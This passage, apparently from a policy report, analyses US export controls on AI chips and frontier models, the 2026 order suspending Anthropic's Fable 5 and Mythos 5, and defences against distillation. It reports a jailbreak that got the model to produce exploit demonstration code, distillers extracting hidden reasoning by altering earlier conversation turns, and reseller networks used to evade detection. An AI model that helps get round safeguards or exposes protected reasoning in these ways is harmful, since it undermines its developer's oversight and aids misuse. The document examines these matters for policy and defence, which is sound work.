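Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were a separate problem. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But in May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce the Biden administration's last chip rule, which appeared to leave the subsidiaries free to buy the chips. The Commerce Department did not correct that impression until 31 May 2026. Nobody has established how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The correction did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

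These changes make it hard to judge the controls by their results. The developer of a Chinese model released in 2026 may have trained it on chips it bought legally, chips a subsidiary bought during the year of confusion, or rented chips. China has never faced strict controls for long, so good Chinese models don't prove that such controls fail.

Renting chips was legal for years. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule in force since 19 November 2026 gets around that position by controlling the chips rather than the rental. It applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according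 to Morrison Foerster. This equals about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

Under this limit, 750 H100s running at the speed in the earlier example could train the same model on MiniMax's 100 billion copied tokens in about 33 hours. Pre-training that model would take almost seven months, and pre-training the much larger models that Chinese developers now build would take longer. A company could stay within the limit and still train on all the answers it can get. The rule is still well matched to the problem, whether or not that was intended, because the company would struggle to build a new base model or run large experiments, and copying can't replace either.

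It covers several related cases too:

- A data centre's owner may need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after it has bought the chips.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Separate sites, each below the limit, apparently do not, so a Chinese company might still spread its experiments or its customers across several of them.
- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the seller reports the deal.
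- Chinese retailers and social media companies can still rent computing for the systems that recommend products and posts.

The exemption for recommendation systems may be hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model. Officials will also consider licence applications case by case, which leaves the government room to be generous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. The rule is interim, and the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

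### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Blablová and Rahman thought that smugglers had probably brought in tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips, alongside the million or so weaker ones that arrived legally in 2024. The smuggled chips matter more than their number suggests, because twenty thousand H100s in one place could finish the pre-training in the earlier example in about eight days. The estimate dates from July 2025, however, and smuggling is hard to measure.

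Chinese companies have also had chips made abroad under false names. TSMC may have made more than 2 million of the main components for Huawei's Ascend 910B processor after American controls cut Huawei off, because the orders came through shell companies. TSMC reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it has followed the rules. The November rule makes such orders harder to place by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a customer's advanced chip isn't meant for a data centre.

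Rented computing was probably the most useful of the workarounds for the developers closest to the frontier. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same newspaper reported in November that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. We would expect such a fall if Chinese customers were leaving, though rental prices move for many reasons.

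Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to figures Chan cited. Nvidia's share had been 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own chips. Chan, too, thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. His market figures support the long-run claim, but Nvidia can't freely supply the Chinese market, so a larger domestic share doesn't mean China has enough chips.

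China has trouble manufacturing advanced chips. The best chipmaking machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and their Dutch maker, ASML, can't sell them to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half the chips from SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Huawei's best chip in 2025 was about a third as fast as Nvidia's B200. Huawei's software was also newer than Nvidia's and crashed more often, so ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to run models for customers and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

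In May 2025 Washington warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American export law and lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning may worry a company with business abroad, but it is unlikely to deter one that operates only in China.

American companies are building ever larger data centres. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that these data centres were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year. Epoch AI expected the leading developers to soon have data centres with millions of chips each, and thought that export controls and China's lag in chipmaking could widen the gap in compute in the near term. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei had trained some language models on its own chips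 by July 2025, but the training runs it disclosed used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training.

Chinese developers can partly compensate for their slower chips by linking more of them together. Chan describes Huawei systems that perform well this way but use more electricity. If China's factories meet their reported target of making five times as many advanced wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) within a year or two, the shortage of advanced chips should ease. Blablová and Rahman expected the shortage to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

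### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that two Chinese developers were short of both American chips and outputs from American models. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, according to two people familiar with the matter, but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective defences against distillation. Z.AI hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

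On 23 November, while customers were waiting for GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.AI has found a way to save compute that doesn't depend on distilling other companies' models, although it has an interest in making this claim while its larger model is late.

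Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. The company is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. It is trying harder to rent computers in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Z.AI is better placed because it has already switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips.

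A person familiar with Moonshot also told Reuters that defences against distillation had slowed the company's work. The person said Moonshot had therefore begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Z.AI, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The missed release date is the most certain part of this account, because anyone can check that GLM-5.5 did not come out in November. The explanation is less certain because it comes from one anonymous person, who called the defences only part of the cause, and large training runs are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Employees may also prefer to blame American obstacles rather than their own mistakes. But Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering, and saying that GLM-5.5 is late because Z.AI can't get enough answers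 from American models undermines that. This makes the report somewhat more believable, especially as a source at a second company described the same difficulty.

If the sources are right, copying was useful enough that losing some of it delayed a flagship model. This is more direct evidence of copying's value than the number of exchanges with Claude, which measures only how much the companies took. Still, a delay of a month or two doesn't show that Z.AI needed answers from American models to build its own, and Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that the loss may be temporary.

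The warnings about computing are forecasts, published by Reuters when the rule had been in force for only a week. Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, but the rule allows amounts below a limit and lets companies apply for licences to exceed it. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule therefore can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, and its effect on Kimi K4 will depend largely on how many of those licences the Commerce Department grants.

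## Export controls on models and on access to them

American export law developed around goods that cross a border. It fits frontier models badly because a model's owner can sell access to it worldwide without sending the model abroad. The government has tried to control models twice, first by restricting exports of their weights and then by restricting their use.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

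In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone in any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved companies. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, puts the threshold at 10^26 training operations and counts eighteen close allies that received preferential treatment. The rule could also cover weights produced abroad with controlled chips, according to the National Law Review.

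The Bureau worried mainly about theft. A thief can send stolen weights anywhere in an instant, so it wanted the best models' weights kept in well-guarded data centres. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreign customers' use of the models through apps and APIs, so it would have done nothing to stop distillation.

Published weights needed no licence. Reddie (2026) explained the practical reason in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*: nobody can contain a model once its weights are public. As a result, an American company would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a customer in India, but could have published the same weights for everyone, including people in China, without one.

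On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told his officials not to enforce it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, so it was still there when the government acted against Anthropic.

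### Why an answer was not an export

Legally, a customer in Paris who uses Claude is using American software over the internet. The Bureau had long treated such use like rented computing, which it did not consider an export. Mayer Brown cites three of the Bureau's opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which apply as long as the customer doesn't receive the source code or the underlying technology. Software companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

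In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the Bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable, though legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about the existing law.

A chatbot's answer can still contain information that the law controls. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify even if a chatbot wrote it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, therefore distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous answers and controlling all use of it. A control on weights fits the law best but wouldn't affect ordinary customers,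 who never receive the weights. Concern about dangerous answers could justify blocking every foreign user only if the company's filters didn't work.

The deemed-export rule makes controlling all use especially awkward inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in San Francisco who has no green card, the law treats this as an export to India. A chip designer can comply by keeping a list of who may see which blueprints, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would have to know the citizenship and immigration status of each one.

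### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had little reason to dismiss the report as a rival's complaint.

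An official told Axios that the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the models and failed (*Scoop*). At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

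The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

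Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Because a customer's software might have been calling Fable in the background, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every such connection and identify which foreign employees could reach the model through it.

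The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argued that a ban of this kind bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. Rozenshtein makes the better objection that barring even some of the researchers could keep out the people needed to fix the problem.

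The severity of the jailbreak remains disputed. David Sacks claimed that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it had tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the claim is specific, and Amazon and the government were in a position to contradict it.

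The order may also have been meant to prevent copying. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

### How the order ended

Two days after the order, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and his authority.

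Lutnick relented in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government could name every organisation that would use it.

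The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced future models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

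Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described the Center's view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide licence requirement. The department has not publicly explained why it changed its mind.

### The legal doubts

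According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

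It isn't clear that a running model counts as "technology" under these rules. The definition covers information required to make or use another controlled item, and the letter named no such item. The department also had to treat using a model as exporting it, despite its three earlier opinions. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreign users regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fears, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

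The procedure was doubtful too. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He argued that is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His argument may hold for the regulation on military intelligence, but it doesn't obviously exempt the department from a process written into the Act.

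The government still has a respectable legal case. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein also called the authority plausible but doubted that it covered all foreign use.

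Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The government then withdrew the order, which restored the company's access to the model and made a ruling less likely. Without a ruling, a future commerce secretary could use the same legal theory again.

### What governs access now

At the end of 2026, American export law had no standing licence requirement aimed at frontier models.

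| What a foreigner receives | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Licence for the most advanced, with exceptions | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No specific control |
| Published weights | No licence | Not covered | No specific control |
| Use through an app or API | No new restriction | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Voluntary government review before release |

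The voluntary review comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. A developer can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order explicitly avoids a licensing system. Kessler told the committee that the order was the current framework, though he expected more rules to follow.

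When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Companies may therefore cooperate out of fear of receiving a letter like Anthropic's. OpenAI complied without one. In late June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step.

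Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. That was accurate in June, but most foreign customers have since had ordinary commercial access. In September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, is available to individual subscribers and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's paid cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

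The government has had more influence over the less restricted models. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. A foreign bank or power company that wanted Mythos 5 therefore depended partly on the US government's goodwill, and had no published criteria to meet or formal decision to appeal.

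### What the order could stop

Switching off a new model works against a company that wants to copy it. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, so even a Chinese developer with a thousand fake American accounts lost it.

The order would have been much less effective if Anthropic had been able to carry it out as written, because a ban on foreigners depends on knowing who is foreign, and proxy resellers make money by hiding that. It kept out people trying to copy the models only because it also kept out every legitimate customer, so the government could hardly sustain it for long.

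The order also could not retrieve answers that a copyist had already collected. At the daily rate that Anthropic alleged against operators affiliated with Alibaba, a copyist could have collected nearly two million exchanges in the three days between Fable's release and the order. A copyist could also keep training on answers from older Claude models.

The order also couldn't restrict published weights, because a letter to an American developer can't withdraw a model that people in other countries have already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order denied foreigners an ability that they could get from a Chinese company. The order could protect only what was unique to Fable and Mythos, and the Amazon report that prompted it may not have involved anything unique to them.

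### Allies and the appeal of open weights

The 2025 rule treated close allies better than other countries. In June 2026 the government initially made no exceptions for them, and the first customers to get Mythos back were American. Axios reported that losing access had weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

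Their paper, published in August, explains why a short interruption could have a lasting effect. A government that uses AI to defend its hospitals and power stations now knows that Washington can withdraw a model within hours, without notice or compensation. American promises of restraint won't fully reassure it, because a later administration could break them. The sensible precaution is to keep a model that nobody else can switch off. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so for most of them this means using an open-weight one, and many of the best are Chinese.

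Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Galileo is a more telling case than the Russian and Chinese systems, because Russia and China would have had military reasons to build theirs anyway. A government can also stop relying on American AI much more easily than it can launch satellites, because it can start by downloading a model file.

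Storing a model's weights gives a country little protection unless it also has the hardware to run them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their next models, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep both the weights and enough computing power to run them in their own countries, and to negotiate guaranteed access to American models.

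So far there is better evidence of resentment than of departures. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders. But Z.AI must have trained the model before the order, so the order helped the company market it but did not prompt the company to build it. They also note that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, but most of that growth must have come before June.

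The government's best reply is that it needed time to strengthen its own security. An official told Axios in June that the models had to stay locked down until that was done, which might take a few weeks. If a hostile intelligence service had used Mythos to break into a power grid, nobody could have undone the damage, whereas customers who lost a model for 18 days could come back. Writing a public rule takes months, but a letter took effect the same evening. Allies also still have good reason to buy American models, because the best closed models remain ahead of the open ones.

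This is a strong argument for being able to pause a model quickly, but a weaker one for Lutnick's order. Defenders need time to find and repair their vulnerabilities, and Mythos was one of their best tools for doing so. American defenders lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski propose publishing the criteria for such orders and keeping access open for allied security agencies and the operators of essential services. Exempting known organisations from the first day would have avoided much of the damage without slowing the order much. It would not have helped an ordinary customer in London, because Anthropic could not quickly tell ordinary customers from resellers posing as them.

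## Detecting, blocking and punishing unauthorised distillation

The June order kept distillers away from Fable 5 only because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Normally an AI company has to keep serving a huge number of customers while blocking the few who want to train a rival model on its answers, and those few try to look like ordinary customers.

### How copyists get in

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but people there can buy access on Taobao, a large shopping site. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, at a fraction of the official price. Most of those buyers probably just wanted to use a good chatbot.

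A company collecting training data needs a large number of answers and can get them through proxy resellers. A reseller spreads one customer's requests over many accounts and mixes them with other people's, so that no account stands out. Anthropic found that these networks also reach Claude through third-party cloud platforms, so closing one account or route doesn't stop the traffic. The software that forwards the requests is publicly available. The House committee found that developers had copied two such projects about 11,000 times, and that operators served customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities.

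A developer copying a model can also avoid dealing with the American companies by buying other people's conversations with their models. A reseller could record everything that passes through its servers, and an app developer with a legitimate account could sell its logs. In both cases, the AI company sees only ordinary customer use. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought that direct attacks might be simple enough to stop but called these purchases an "elusive vector".

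### Finding copyists among the customers

A single request rarely reveals that a customer is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable from one customer but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and coordinate the timing of their requests. According to SecureWorld, the NSA, CISA and FBI also told companies in their September advisory to watch for new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately. Honest customers do some of these things too. A business starting a big project may use its full allowance on the first day, and a researcher testing a model may send it thousands of nearly identical questions.

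Copyists are also rare, which makes even an accurate detector wrong much of the time. Take a hypothetical company with a million accounts, of which copyists run 500. Its detector catches 90% of the copyists and wrongly flags just 1% of the honest customers. It therefore flags 450 copyists and 9,995 honest customers, so about 96% of the flagged accounts are innocent. In general, the share of flagged accounts that belong to copyists is

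$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of all accounts that copyists run, $s$ the share of copyists the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest customers it wrongly flags. When $p$ is tiny, even a small $f$ swamps the result.

A second check helps a great deal. If the hypothetical company puts the flagged accounts through another test with the same error rates, about 405 copyists and 100 honest customers remain flagged, so about 80% of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second test's errors differ from the first's. A university running a large batch of test questions might well be flagged by both.

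Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to the Chinese journalist 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. If the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand, at random, a developer sending 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of having at least one blocked. Real mistakes are probably less random, repeatedly affecting the few customers whose work resembles distillation while most never notice the classifier. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so customers sometimes pay for harmless requests that were blocked by mistake.

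Identity checks are an alternative, but they burden students, researchers and small companies. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. Genuine applicants now have to prove more than before, while someone who wants to copy a model can pay a reseller to pass the checks for them.

### Making the answers less useful

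Companies can also limit what copyists learn through accounts they haven't detected. The reasoning trace is the most valuable thing to hide. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8, and 许 reports that students given the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while those given only summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces makes the copy weaker, but training on summaries still produces a fairly capable programmer. It also prevents honest customers from reading how the model reached its answer and seeing where it went wrong.

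Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, and software using the API sends it back with each new message to give Claude the full context. Some distillers got Claude to reveal this reasoning by altering the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company closed this gap, first for accounts created from 31 August 2026 and then for all API accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The system now returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. This also affects legitimate software, because many programs shorten long conversations to save money. Developers have to either rewrite these programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use far more tokens.

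Watermarking a model's answers would help prove distillation more than prevent it. A company can slightly adjust the model's word choices to leave a faint statistical pattern in its text, then look for that pattern in the output of a model it suspects was trained on that text. But the distiller can weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers before training on them, and a watermark strong enough to be useful may make the answers slightly worse for all users.

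The September advisory went further and recommended giving suspected copyists worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them, because they could switch accounts if they knew. The agencies wanted companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any such change, but as SecureWorld points out, companies must first distinguish researchers from copyists. Honest heavy users may now reasonably wonder whether they are getting the model they pay for.

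In June, Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 and promised that suspected distillation requests would visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026). Researchers had objected that secretly degraded answers could distort their evaluations. Accounts differ on what the hidden safeguards covered. WinBuzzer describes them as measures against distillation, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch announcement had already promised to tell users about those, and had left out a separate set aimed at work on building frontier models. The researchers' objection applies in either case. Three months after the apology, the government recommended much the same secrecy.

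### Sharing intelligence and holding models back

Copyists spread their traffic over several companies, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic shares technical signs of copying with other developers and cloud providers, but Toner told the Senate that companies' lawyers advise them to limit such exchanges because they might break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. She asked the Justice Department to state clearly what sharing it allows. Just Security expects narrow sharing of security information to survive a legal challenge, and cites as precedent a 2014 government statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cyberattacks. Sharing also affects customers' privacy, since one company could pass a mistaken suspicion about them to every other provider.

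The surest defence is to keep the strongest model off general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to only about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. A customer copying the model would be easy to spot among so few, but everyone else has to go without it. That same month, however, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

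Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the figure would miss anyone who has found a new way in or who buys old conversations. The best outside evidence that the defences work comes from the source who partly blamed such measures for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

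Anthropic also says it gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copyists away, 许 reports. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth about $15 million. A large company can afford to lose that, but a smaller one might be tempted to keep the customer. Anthropic warns that copyists will move to less protected models unless other providers act too, and Moonshot has reportedly already moved.

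### Why the law fits badly

The American companies could sue, but none of the usual legal grounds quite covers what the copyists do.

A breach of the terms of service is the easiest claim to understand. But the terms bind only whoever accepted them, who may be a reseller rather than the company that trained on the answers. A developer that bought old conversations may never have accepted any terms.

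Copyright gives developers even weaker protection against distillation. American copyright law protects human authors, so text that Claude wrote on its own probably has no copyright owner. Copyright also covers wording rather than skill, and a student model can learn to fix software without repeating its teacher's sentences. American developers would find it awkward to sue, since they face several lawsuits from writers, artists and media organisations over their own training data, as CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes.

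Trade-secret law looks more promising. It protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that someone else acquires by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation, which would fit the use of fake accounts, but the law explicitly permits reverse engineering. Answers that a company sells to any customer are hardly secret, though a model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that the capabilities taken might together qualify as a trade secret, but admits that this would be a novel interpretation. Toner suggests that copying could also count as taking a trade secret if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

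Even with a good legal theory, a company would have to prove that particular answers from its model produced particular abilities in a competitor's model. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists this among the obstacles, along with the difficulty of pursuing people overseas under American computer-fraud law.

### What Washington has done

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios. It promised to share information with American companies about those who copy models, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, a presidential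 memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying, according to GovExec (2026).

IAPS objected that NSTM-4 named no penalties and did not address copiers' access to chips, including rented ones. The November rule on overseas data centres has since dealt with much of the rented computing, although it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy models. Most of the penalties are still proposals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes three of the measures in the table.

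| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | List copyists publicly and allow sanctions | A House committee approved it 43–0 in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on stopping distillation | Two House members announced it in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from Chinese models and software built on them | Two House members introduced it in October |
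| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from Chinese models and others derived from them | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Entity List designation for distillation | Require licences, normally refused, for exports to the companies named | No designations by mid-October |

The Model Theft Act is the main attempt to punish copying. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify who is copying models and which networks supply them with accounts. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security supports this discretion because it would let the government bargain by holding off if a company stopped copying. The Act would also require findings on how much each developer relies on distillation, which the public evidence doesn't show.

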